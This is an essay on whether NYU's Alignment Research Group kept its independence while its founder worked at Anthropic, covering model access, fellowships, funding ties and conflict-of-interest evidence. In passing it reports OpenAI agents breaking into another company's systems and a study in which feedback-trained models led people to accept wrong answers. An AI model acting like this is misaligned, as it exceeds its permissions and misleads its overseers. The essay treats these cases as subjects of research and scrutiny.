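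*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model matched the level a commercial model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a different combination of tests and found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

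A university researcher can now download a model that is, by this measure, a few months old, retrain it and record its activations. In 2022 that would have been possible only with much weaker models or with a company's permission. This weakens the case for working at Anthropic in 2026 more than the case for Bowman's original decision. Raschka's comparison starts in May 2024, so it doesn't cover most of Bowman's time leading ARG.

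Open weights also can't replace everything. Raschka compared them with the best models on sale to the public, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Results from Kimi don't show whether Claude has the same fault, which Anthropic's customers would want to know.

Cost is another obstacle for a group like ARG, even when open weights remove the need for permission. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, nearly half of what NYU offered on a good day in 2023. Retraining the whole model would take several times as many.

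So safety research needs frontier models to answer questions about a particular company's models, especially before release, and about how those models change during training. It needs them much less for general questions about how language models behave, and that need has fallen further since 2022.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. It is the best test of whether researchers needed a job at a company to use its private models. Several ARG members helped with the contest, and six of the contest paper's named authors, including Bowman and Ethan Perez, listed NYU as an affiliation.

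One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether models can tell if a bet was a good decision. A typical question describes someone with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5, who takes the bet and happens to win. The correct answer is that the decision was bad. But the prompt first gives ten examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. Small models mostly guess, while larger ones learn from the examples to judge the bet by its outcome and so consistently get the question wrong.

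The contest worked like this:

1. Entrants wrote at least 300 examples of a task and tested them on GPT-3.
2. The organisers ran the entries on other models, including private ones that entrants could not use. This showed whether a task had found a general weakness or only a quirk of GPT-3.
3. Entrants in the first of two rounds got results and reviewers' comments, and could improve their tasks and enter again.
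4. The organisers awarded prizes for tasks that were important and showed the effect robustly.

They received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, mainly because no task demonstrated serious enough real-world consequences.

Anthropic let the organisers use unreleased research models that predated the first version of Claude, and one of its employees helped with the tests. DeepMind's staff ran the entries on two of its private models, Gopher and Chinchilla. OpenAI supplied credits and help with its public models. After the contest, it shared GPT-4's results on five of the tasks, though the organisers learned little about the versions it had used.

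DeepMind's help suggests that employment wasn't necessary for access. None of the organisers listed DeepMind as an affiliation, although two people on the paper listed Google, which had the same parent company. With a good enough project, the organisers could get results from private models by asking a company to run the tests, without working there or being given the models.

The organisers got more from Anthropic, where Bowman and Perez also worked, than from DeepMind. DeepMind gave them results for finished models of different sizes. Anthropic gave them the same kind of results, plus results for 15 snapshots of its models taken during training, from early on until the models had processed 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

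The snapshots let the organisers see when in training a failure appeared, while the finished models alone would have shown only that the models failed. In one task, models had to break a repetitive pattern when told to. Accuracy dropped sharply at about a billion tokens of training for all the Anthropic models except the smallest, where the drop came later.

The ties probably helped secure this access, but the evidence is only one contest, and DeepMind may have had practical reasons for offering less. McKenzie and colleagues state that Bowman did his part of the work while at NYU, and Perez while at NYU and the nonprofit FAR AI. Their jobs at Anthropic may have made it easier to ask for access, but the paper doesn't record who arranged it.

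### Routes that don't need a job

Outsiders have had other ways to use Anthropic's models for as long as ARG has existed. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes a special access programme for researchers interested in safety and the effects of AI on society. Some of them had access to Claude from 2022, before it was on sale. Anthropic allowed this only "in select cases", so an unknown doctoral student could not count on it, though a professor with a good reputation and a relevant project might have had a reasonable chance.

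Korbak and colleagues got access to OpenAI's models in a similar way, through a programme for academics that also gave them credits to pay for using the models. OpenAI now subsidises queries through its Researcher Access Program, and particularly encourages researchers who are early in their careers or short of money to apply.

Fellowships offer more access. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, people spend four months on a safety question with a mentor from the company. They don't need a doctorate or published papers. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. MATS arranges similar projects with mentors from several companies and nonprofits.

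| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | $3,850 a week (for groups starting in May and July 2026) | About $15,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks from 19 January | $6,400 a month, with housing and meals | Up to $16,000 a month for technical projects |
| MATS, summer 2027 | 1 June to 20 August | $19,200 in total, with housing and food | $24,000 in total |
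| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Six months from September 2026 | A stipend | Use of OpenAI's models |

Applications for the MATS winter programme closed in September, but applications for the summer programme open on 17 December 2026. After the winter programme, fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS reports that more than 80% of applicants receive it.

These terms are generous compared with a university's. Anthropic's weekly stipend would come to about $200,000 over a full year, more than twice the minimum salary ARG advertised for its postdoc in 2023. If a high-end GPU rents for $3 an hour, $15,000 a month would keep about seven running continuously. One fellow could therefore use almost a quarter as many GPUs as several NYU research units shared on a good day in 2023.

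The publication terms are less clear. Anthropic wants fellows to produce something public, such as a paper, and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. In its call for applicants, it doesn't say whether it reviews papers before publication or can delay or stop them. MATS lists no publication conditions in its call either. OpenAI also expects its fellows to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset, according to Waters (2026) in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*.

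Fellows don't necessarily get to examine Claude's weights or watch it train, however. Anthropic told applicants for its mid-2026 groups that they would mainly use open models and public APIs. Researchers elsewhere have the same tools, but fellows would have much more money and advice from the company's staff.

The fellowship also involves close ties with Anthropic. Mentors propose the projects, and over 35% of past fellows later took full-time jobs at the company. None of the five ARG researchers whose next jobs are known went there. Judging by these figures, the fellowship has been a more effective way for Anthropic to recruit than ARG was.

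Governments can also supply computing. Geodesic Research, a safety group that relies on philanthropic funding, used Isambard-AI, a British cluster, for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute provided access to the cluster, and the researchers wrote that they could not have done the work without it. They used credits from Anthropic and OpenAI for smaller parts of the project, such as generating text and grading answers. So a group can now train models for its experiments without having anyone on a company's payroll.

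Researchers therefore mostly don't need a job or a close collaboration to make public queries or get moderate amounts of computing. For early models, it varies, since companies have shared them with outsiders when they chose to. Researchers still largely need such a tie to get access to Claude's weights, its training runs and Anthropic's internal records, for which there doesn't seem to be an open application route.

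### What came back to NYU

If Bowman's position gave NYU students access to Anthropic's private models or computers, the students' papers are the obvious place to look for evidence of it, because researchers normally thank whoever supplied their models and computers, both as a courtesy and to disclose the connection.

Of four NYU papers from 2023 and 2024, only the Inverse Scaling paper thanks Anthropic for the use of its models. The pretraining and debate papers thank OpenAI for access to models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up to the debate experiment, acknowledges credits from OpenAI and in-kind support from NYU and Constellation, an AI safety research centre.

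That paper is the nearest thing to evidence that students benefited directly. Some of the NYU researchers who worked on it certainly received results from unreleased Anthropic models, but it isn't clear whether any of them could run the models themselves or whether Anthropic's staff ran everything.

There is no public evidence that Bowman's leave let any NYU student use Anthropic's computers or work directly with its unreleased models. Four papers are a small sample, and acknowledgements can be incomplete. Still, if such access had been routine, the group would probably not have depended on OpenAI so often.

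The June 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, on training a model without human labels, involved much deeper access. The team trained an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet and worked with Anthropic's production data, and one member repeated some of the results on the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. No joint work with NYU has come much closer to a company's internal records. But no NYU students were authors, and the only NYU author, He He, may not have used the models or data directly.

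NYU may have gained more from Bowman's knowledge than from Anthropic's equipment. While he was still advising students, he could steer them away from a question that better models were about to make irrelevant, or towards one that developers were struggling with. The follow-up debate paper thanks both him and ARG for feedback. An employee can give such advice without revealing anything confidential, and almost none of it is recorded in print.

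Researchers could get some of this knowledge without a job at Anthropic. In his launch essay on NYU's website, Bowman complained that serious researchers still claimed language models couldn't handle negation. He thought ten minutes with OpenAI's public test page should be enough to refute that claim. If so, part of the problem with academic research was that people weren't using tools they already had.

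One of the winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize inserted the word "not" into ordinary test questions, and many larger models did worse on it than smaller ones. Someone who tried one good model for ten minutes could see that it often handled negation, but finding this weakness required tests on many models, some of them private.

The public has gained more visibly than NYU's students. McKenzie and colleagues released all the winning tasks under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and put the results from the private models online. Bowman also published his sandwiching experiment as a paper, though the model it used wasn't released. There is therefore good evidence that the results come back to the public, but for NYU the evidence is mainly advice, one contest and the experience of a few professors.

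### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic also got useful research from NYU. It used NYU's QuALITY questions in its 2022 experiment. Two years later, Wen, Bowman and the others began their study of misleading answers by teaching a model to imitate the answers and arguments from NYU's debate experiment. People had spent months producing those arguments, and NYU had paid them with money from philanthropists and the US government.

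Anthropic gained especially much from the Inverse Scaling Prize relative to what it contributed. It provided access to some old research models and an employee's help, and received 11 tested examples of weaknesses in language models, several of which clearly affected its own models. Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes, and members of the public did much of the creative work by thinking of the tasks.

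Anthropic also gained people, above all Bowman, whose research record is rare in the field. According to MATS, he has studied neural network language models since 2012 and has an h-index of 70, meaning at least 70 of his papers have at least 70 citations each.

His standing probably helped the company too. A paper on AI safety may seem more credible to other academics if one of its authors is a professor at a well-known university, and students may be more willing to join a company where someone they respect already works. Nobody has measured either effect at Anthropic, and a young company publishing good research might have earned the same reputation without him.

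Most of what NYU produced was just as available to Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI or Google could download QuALITY, the debate transcripts or the Inverse Scaling tasks and use them in the same way, but they couldn't get Bowman's working time.

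## Independence and whether the ties reduce it

No public record shows Anthropic giving ARG a grant, but the group's independence depends on more than funding. A student with government funding can still have an adviser who works for an AI company, or choose a topic with a company job in mind.

Independence has at least four parts, and a group can have some of them without the others.

| Kind of independence | What would weaken it | What is known about ARG |
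|---|---|---|
| Money | A company, or someone with a stake in it, pays for the research | No known grant from Anthropic. Early funding came from Open Philanthropy, which has links to the company |
| Employment | People who do or supervise the research also work for the company | Bowman led the group while working at Anthropic, from 2022 to 2024 by his own dates |
| Choice of questions | The company's interests affect which topics researchers take up or drop | The group's 2022 agenda was close to Bowman's work at Anthropic, but also to his earlier interests |
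| Control of publication | The company can delay, change or stop a paper | No public agreement gives Anthropic this power, though its own rules may bind authors who work there |

A conflict of interest is also different from bias. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning clinical trials, notes that such a conflict is a risk of undue influence, not evidence of wrongdoing.

Suppose an NYU student finds that Claude fails a test more often than GPT-4 and shows the draft to an adviser who works at Anthropic. The adviser has a conflict of interest as soon as the draft arrives. Asking for another experiment because the design is weak isn't biased, but it is biased to ask for one the adviser wouldn't have requested had GPT-4 done worse. The student may not be able to tell which reason led to the request, and the adviser may not know either.

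Bowman had a conflict of interest in this sense from 2022 to 2024, because he supervised university research on language models while working for a company that sells them. It is much harder to find out whether the conflict biased anything.

### The argument against the ties

The case that the ties cost ARG its independence has four premises:

1. Someone who works for a company has a reason to favour it.
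2. That interest can reach the rest of a research group through supervision, joint papers and members' hopes of a job.
3. It can then change which topics the group studies, what it finds or what it leaves unsaid.
4. Disclosing the tie doesn't remove the influence.

These ties could reduce researchers' independence without anyone being dishonest. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They believed that the vast majority of academics mean well, but that people can absorb a company's way of seeing things by taking its money or spending a lot of time there.

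### What employees have at stake

Employees usually want their employer to do well, and many at Anthropic also own part of the company. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires when they sell their vested shares (the ones they have fully earned). Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

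Leaving the company doesn't necessarily end this interest. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. A former employee who kept some shares would still gain if the company did well.

In its October 2026 share filing, Anthropic described a Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. Holders can vote on certain limited matters, but the stock has no economic rights, so any wealth comes from other shares.

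US companies generally publish the holdings of directors, top executives and large investors, but not of ordinary employees. For example, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each co-founder has about 240 million shares. No comparable figures are public for most of Anthropic's researchers, so outsiders can't tell what a particular researcher owns, if anything.

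Anthropic's co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company matches employees' charitable gifts of shares with shares of its own. This makes personal greed a less convincing explanation of what people do, but it doesn't remove the financial interest, because someone who plans to give their shares to a malaria charity still has a good reason to want them to be valuable.

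The best reply to this premise is that Anthropic needs accurate safety research. If a method of supervising models doesn't work, the company is better off learning that from an NYU paper than from an accident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also welcomed criticism. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints in full a reply in which he wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism basically every day. That is reassuring, although it is harder for a junior researcher to criticize the company than for its chief executive to welcome criticism.

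Anthropic employees have a reason to favour the company, but it is not always clear what that would involve. Anthropic benefits from knowing its models' faults, and it may also benefit if customers don't hear about them.

### How the interest could reach students

An adviser's employer can matter even to students who have no tie to it. Bowman helped design the debate experiment, commented on drafts, and could refer people to Anthropic once he had worked closely with them.

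Some evidence on co-authorship comes from medicine. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-sponsored trials. Of those with at least one author who worked in industry, 91.5% favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 78.8% of those with none.

This fits the worry that a company's employees affect the papers they help to write. But companies may put their own people on the trials they most expect to succeed, which would produce the same gap. Companies sponsored all 409 trials, whereas ARG's joint papers mostly relied on money from sources other than Anthropic.

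Most of Bowman's doctoral students also had some protection because they had a second adviser at NYU, who could have overruled him or given different advice. None of the five researchers whose next jobs are known went to Anthropic, though they could still have shaped their work in the hope of being hired there.

Wanting a job at Anthropic seems more likely to discourage students from criticizing the company's decisions than from criticizing its technology. Anthropic's safety teams hire people to find faults in models, so a student who discovered a serious one in Claude might improve their chances. The same student might be more cautious about arguing that Anthropic shouldn't have released the model.

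This premise is fairly convincing for people who worked closely with Bowman while he led ARG, but weaker for the rest of the group, such as students who worked only with Mengye Ren.

### Evidence from drug research

The best evidence that sponsors influence findings comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

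Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 other studies had a favourable result, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

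The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Reviewers who checked only those features would have missed the problem. A sponsor can, for example, choose a weak rival treatment for comparison and then run an otherwise careful trial. A researcher could do much the same with language models by choosing a benchmark on which a favoured model does well.

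There are three problems with applying Cochrane's figure to ARG. It measures the effect of a manufacturer's money, while the known link between ARG and Anthropic was through people's jobs. It concerns tests of products on sale or about to be, while most of ARG's papers tested methods. It is also less clear which result Anthropic would want from an ARG paper than which result a drug company wants from a trial.

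Industry-sponsored studies don't always report more favourable results either. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments on a class of cholesterol drugs. Results were favourable in 9 of 19 studies with industry sponsorship (47%) and in 18 of 25 without it (72%). With so few studies, the gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a bias towards the sponsor.

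One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials wants to know early if a drug doesn't work. Much of ARG's research was at a similarly early stage. If Anthropic relied on debate to supervise its models, it would gain little from a study that wrongly found that debate works. Research that tests Claude itself is more like a late-stage drug trial.

### Evidence from technology research

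Studies of technology companies are closer to ARG's subject, but they mostly measure how common company ties are, not whether ties change results.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of all 267 research professors on the tenure track in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. The funding of the other 118 is unknown, so the share among all 267 could be from 29% to 73%. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of the 33 with known funding had received grants or awards from such a company. When student fellowships and past jobs are also counted, 32 of the 33 had ties to one.

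The paper predates Anthropic, and its sample did not include NYU. It counts any award at any point in a career, so a small prize from years ago has the same weight as a current job. It is good evidence that ARG's situation is not unusual in computer science, but not that the professors with company money reached different conclusions from the others.

A later study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), did look for a difference in topics. It examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and found that 49% had an author who had recently worked for, received money from or published with staff of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the 295 articles showed a tie anywhere in the published text, so readers could not have learned of most of the ties from the articles.

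Articles with company ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. This could mean that companies drew attention towards users' behaviour and away from their own products, or that they chose to work with people who already studied users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't claim to have shown which explanation is right.

This is probably the most useful comparison for ARG, because social media researchers also depend on companies for access to what they study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) says more generally that the technology companies that regulation might affect also control the data needed to study their products.

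Bak-Coleman and colleagues also defined ties broadly, counting each one for three to five years depending on the journal. By that definition, anyone who published with Bowman in April 2024 still had a tie to Anthropic throughout 2026, even if they had moved to a university or a government institute.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, including Anthropic and NYU. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

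The difference between 4% and 6% is small, and most academics ignored these subjects too, which is evidence against blaming jobs at companies for the gap. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities. They used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers and keywords to find the high-stakes ones, so the percentages are rough.

They suggest that the companies choose their topics partly for commercial reasons and partly because of a philosophy that gives priority to unlikely but catastrophic risks. They think this philosophy spread to universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which was Bowman's model for ARG. If they are right, ARG could have ended up with an agenda much like Anthropic's because both drew on the same ideas, without any influence from the company.

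Companies can also influence academics who have no ties to them by publishing widely read papers. Strauss and colleagues counted papers on generative AI, dividing credit for each among its authors' institutions. By that count, Anthropic's 62 papers had 8,127 citations in total, while NYU's 411 had 7,136. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar advantage for papers funded by large technology companies. Even if NYU and Anthropic had no formal ties, NYU's students could still read Anthropic's research and build on it.

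### Bad news about models

ARG's researchers have published quite a lot of bad news, which suggests the ties did not make them unwilling to do so. The Inverse Scaling Prize published failures of Anthropic's research models. The debate experiment found no benefit when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. In the 2024 study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, three of the nine authors listed Anthropic as an affiliation, and the main finding was that ordinary training from human feedback can make people accept more wrong answers.

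That study is the best evidence against a simple claim of suppression, because Anthropic and its competitors all use human feedback. But the finding applies to the whole industry, so it doesn't make Claude look worse than GPT-4. It may even help a company that presents itself as unusually careful, by showing that the problem it works on is real, whereas a drug company has no similar way to benefit from learning that its drug fails.

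In Bowman's 2022 sandwiching experiment at Anthropic, leaving out the two strongest participants probably made the model look more helpful. A critic could see this as the kind of favourable choice that a company job encourages, though outsiders know about the effect because the researchers reported the exclusions and those two people's scores.

### Models the researchers didn't test

The choice of models raises more concern about independence. Of the four confirmed joint papers with experiments, three did not test an Anthropic model. The fourth used Claude to demonstrate a method that mostly worked, and 10 of its 15 authors listed Anthropic as an affiliation.

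Some of this has practical explanations. Claude was not yet on sale when the pretraining paper came out in February 2023, and OpenAI had given the researchers free credits. But these reasons don't fully explain the April 2024 paper on models that prefer their own writing. Claude would have been hard to retrain, but the researchers could presumably have tested it without retraining, as they did GPT-4.

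A paper by Bowman, an Anthropic employee, and two co-authors reported a flaw in two competitors' models but did not test Claude. The researchers may have wanted to avoid embarrassing Bowman's employer, which would be troubling. A more innocent possibility is that testing Claude would have worsened his conflict of interest, since critics might not have believed a good result. The researchers may also have thought three models were enough.

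### Topics outside the agenda

None of the five strands in ARG's 2022 agenda concerned AI companies' conduct, such as whether they release models too early or describe the models' risks honestly. Anthropic might well prefer that a university group not study these questions. But Bowman regarded them as part of AI governance, a neighbouring field, and he recruited mostly people who did experiments on language models. He had similar interests before he joined Anthropic.

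Outsiders can't see which projects a group considered and dropped. A student may have decided against writing a paper critical of Anthropic, or nobody may have thought of one. ARG has no publication list, so critical papers could also exist but be hard to find.

Counting papers wouldn't show whether the ties cause bias either. Suppose 60% of alignment papers without company ties had results favorable to Anthropic, and ties raised this to 76%, as in the example based on Cochrane's ratio. Researchers would need roughly 130 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ARG has five confirmed joint papers and another eight likely ones. A bias as large as the one in drug research could go undetected, so the lack of visible bias is only weak evidence that there was none.

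### Microsoft's gift

In July 2026 Microsoft gave ARG $25,000. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs, with no predefined deliverables and no aim of steering research towards the company's products. Microsoft wanted to strengthen independent safety research and to build long-term collaboration between universities and its security teams. If the other labs each received as much as ARG, the gifts totalled $450,000.

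Independence is harder to judge because of who received the money. NYU stated in its 30 July notice that Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren lead the group. The notice gave Bowman's NYU title but didn't mention that he was on leave or worked at Anthropic. By November 2025, Bowman's own website already listed his leadership as past, with the dates 2022–24.

There are several innocent ways to explain this:

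- Someone at NYU may have copied an old description. The Center for Data Science's entry on Bowman's leave was also out of date that summer.
- NYU may list the founder as a leader out of courtesy, although He and Ren make the decisions.
- Bowman's dates may cover the period when he was active, while he formally kept the role.
- He may have taken the role up again after November 2025.

Bowman may have had a say in how ARG used the gift, which would be more troubling. An employee of one AI company would then have helped decide how a university group spent another company's money, under a scheme meant to support independent research. Microsoft may have known this and not minded, but readers of NYU's notice would not have known.

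Even if Bowman had no say, there is still a smaller problem. NYU would have put a well-known researcher's name on a group he no longer led, which could make the group look more experienced than it was and would have made it harder to tell who was responsible for the work.

It seems most likely that the description is out of date, since that fits Bowman's own dates and his gradual withdrawal from supervision. The application for the gift, or the name of whoever controls the account, would settle the question, but neither is public.

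NYU could easily have avoided the mistake of leaving out Anthropic. The University of Washington did better with the same scheme. Emily Tseng, a professor there, also received $25,000 for her lab, and had come to the university from a fellowship at Microsoft Research. Pistorius (2026) mentioned the fellowship in the announcement, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, so readers could decide how much a recent tie to the donor mattered.

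### Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic

ARG's early money came from Open Philanthropy, not Anthropic. But most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it, according to a spokesperson cited by AsiaOne.

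Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He now works at Anthropic and led the development of the new version of its safety policy released in February 2026, as Transformer reported.

Moskovitz was an early investor, so he probably already had the stake in April 2022. If so, he stood to gain from Anthropic's success when his fortune paid for ARG's first project. Here too, a conflict of interest is not evidence of bias. The April 2022 grants went to about two dozen recipients, most with no known connection to Anthropic, and there is no sign that the funder asked ARG for particular results.

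Open Philanthropy staff who investigate grants must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict, including family, close friends and former employers, and update it at least once a year. This rule should cover a grant officer whose spouse works at the company in question, but it doesn't cover a donor's own investments. The lists don't seem to be public.

Alexander Berger, who runs the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, rejects the idea that it belongs to Anthropic's camp. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient does fund scrutiny of AI companies. One of its grantees, Redwood Research, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so this doesn't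 show how Coefficient's grantees would treat Anthropic.

The links may matter more in future than they did in 2022. Coefficient now raises money from other donors, and people expect Anthropic's employees to be among them. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the budget for checking AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' value. Money for checks could run out in a crash, when companies might be most tempted to cut corners.

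METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. A university group would find such a policy harder to follow. NYU's researchers can turn down Anthropic's money easily enough, but if they also turned down Coefficient's, they would lose one of the largest funders in their field.

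### Naming the tie

The simplest remedy is to list both employers on every paper, as Bowman did on four of the confirmed joint ones. Readers can then look more carefully at the parts where a company's interest could matter. But this doesn't cover advisers who aren't authors, or notices such as NYU's. The acknowledgements could name any adviser who works at a company and state that job.

Disclosure may also affect readers less than people hope. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes an experiment in which general practitioners read summaries of drug trials. Some summaries disclosed nothing, some gave the funding source, and some gave both the funding source and the authors' conflicts of interest. The researchers found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions.

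Computer scientists may not judge a paper differently when they see "Anthropic" under its title, if doctors don't much change their minds about a drug trial when they learn who paid for it. Abdalla and Abdalla see disclosure as only a sign that a problem exists. Disclosure is still necessary, because without it nobody would know which papers to check.

### Stepping aside

Recusal goes further, because it changes who makes the decision. If a student's draft shows Claude doing badly, the adviser from Anthropic could comment on the methods and leave an NYU colleague with no company job to decide whether the paper is ready. The same should apply to a draft about GPT-4, since Anthropic also has an interest in how its competitors look.

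The group would keep most of the benefit of the adviser's knowledge, and the student would have someone else to turn to. ARG could have done this fairly easily from 2022, because most of Bowman's students already had another adviser. They may have done so informally. The arrangement would not have helped much with the choice of topics, which comes long before a draft.

Abdalla and Abdalla prefer a stricter approach, which they call sequestration: ending relationships between companies and academics or cutting them back severely. At NYU, this would have forced Bowman to choose between his two employers in 2022. The group would have been much more clearly independent, but it would have lost his knowledge of what a frontier company was working on. Abdalla and Abdalla admit that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies give access to their systems. They want laws requiring companies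 to open those systems to academics who have no ties to the companies.

### Letting other people check

Data release and outside replication are the best protection for findings, because they work even if the original researchers were biased. For example, other researchers were able to test the Inverse Scaling Prize's winning tasks on a larger model, and they found that most of the trends reversed. The published results were accurate for the models tested, but readers who generalised from them would have been wrong.

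This works less well for experiments on private models. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat Bowman's 2022 experiment exactly, because the company didn't release the model. Others could still run the same design on another model, and open-weight models have made that cheaper. For a paper about Claude itself, Anthropic would have to give an outside team the same access the authors had.

Neither approach can correct for research questions that nobody pursues. A group can partly address this by having several professors with different employers and funders, so that a student whose idea doesn't appeal to one can take it to another. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a nonprofit, funds fellowships for university students, partly because universities are a more neutral place to do research involving people. A fellowship like that gives a student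 more freedom to choose a topic the adviser's employer wouldn't like.

A group could also keep a short public list of the projects it dropped, with a sentence on why. Most of the reasons would be ordinary, such as a lack of time or a failed pilot, but outsiders might notice if the group kept dropping projects critical of one company.

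## Influence from inside a frontier company

Even if none of ARG's findings were biased, its founder was working for a company that builds the technology he worried about. Having him and other safety researchers on staff may have made Anthropic more careful, but it may also have helped the company move faster or look safer than it was.

Influence here means changing what a company does. A safety researcher has influence if the company releases a model later, or with better safeguards, because that researcher had the job rather than someone else. Influence is different from access, since someone can read a company's internal records without changing any of its decisions. It is also different from complicity, which is a share of the responsibility for harm that a person's work contributes to. A researcher who argued against a dangerous release could still be complicit in it if their work helped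 make the model good enough to sell.

### The career advice in ARG's founding essay

In his launch essay, Bowman recommended jobs at Anthropic and other companies despite the danger he saw in some of their work. His reasons are spread across the essay and fit together roughly like this:

1. Companies will keep building more powerful models. They expect larger models to pay for themselves, even before anyone knows what those models will be able to do. Bowman thought that even significant regulation in the US or Europe was unlikely to delay global progress by more than a couple of years.
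2. To avoid accidental catastrophes, every group that could build very powerful AI has to understand and use good alignment techniques.
3. Too few people are working on those techniques.
4. So if a dangerous company is hiring people to work on safety, it is worth making sure they succeed.

This argument also assumes that the company will use successful safety research to reduce the danger, and not only to release its next model sooner. Bowman didn't argue for that premise. The same technique can do both. Training on human feedback makes a model more likely to do what people want, which also makes it easier to sell. If a company treats every safety improvement as permission to build something more capable, its safety researchers could succeed and leave the overall risk roughly unchanged.

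### Carlsmith's case for joining

Joe Carlsmith led a team at Open Philanthropy, ARG's early funder, that studied how advanced AI might affect the world. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the guidance on Claude's character and behavior. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

Carlsmith's main argument is that frontier companies are unusually well placed to study alarming behaviour in the newest models and publish what they find, set an example for the rest of the industry, and push for sensible regulation. He thought Anthropic was more likely than most to do these things, and that their value outweighed the harm the company did by adding to the race between companies. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He admitted that this thought experiment can mislead, partly because Anthropic's staff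 would all be doing something else.

He also didn't think his decision depended on whether Anthropic was good for the world overall, because one person's work can do good inside a harmful organisation. But he warned that employees should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever their organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company needs a specific reason to think their job is an exception.

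Carlsmith recorded serious doubts about the company he was joining:

- He put the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) safely.
- He was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. There might come a time when it should drop out of the race, and he wished he were more confident that it would.
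- Anthropic might already employ too many of the field's safety researchers, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise it.
- Working there might distort his own views, and might lead the public to trust the company more than it should.

Before he started, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He could publish anything else as long as he made clear he was speaking for himself. If he found he couldn't write as he wanted to, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

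Carlsmith's argument is narrower than Bowman's. He defended one job, which hardly exists outside the company, and said he would leave if it turned out to be a mistake. Little of his argument applies to a researcher whose experiments could run just as well on a university's computers.

### Bengio's case for leaving

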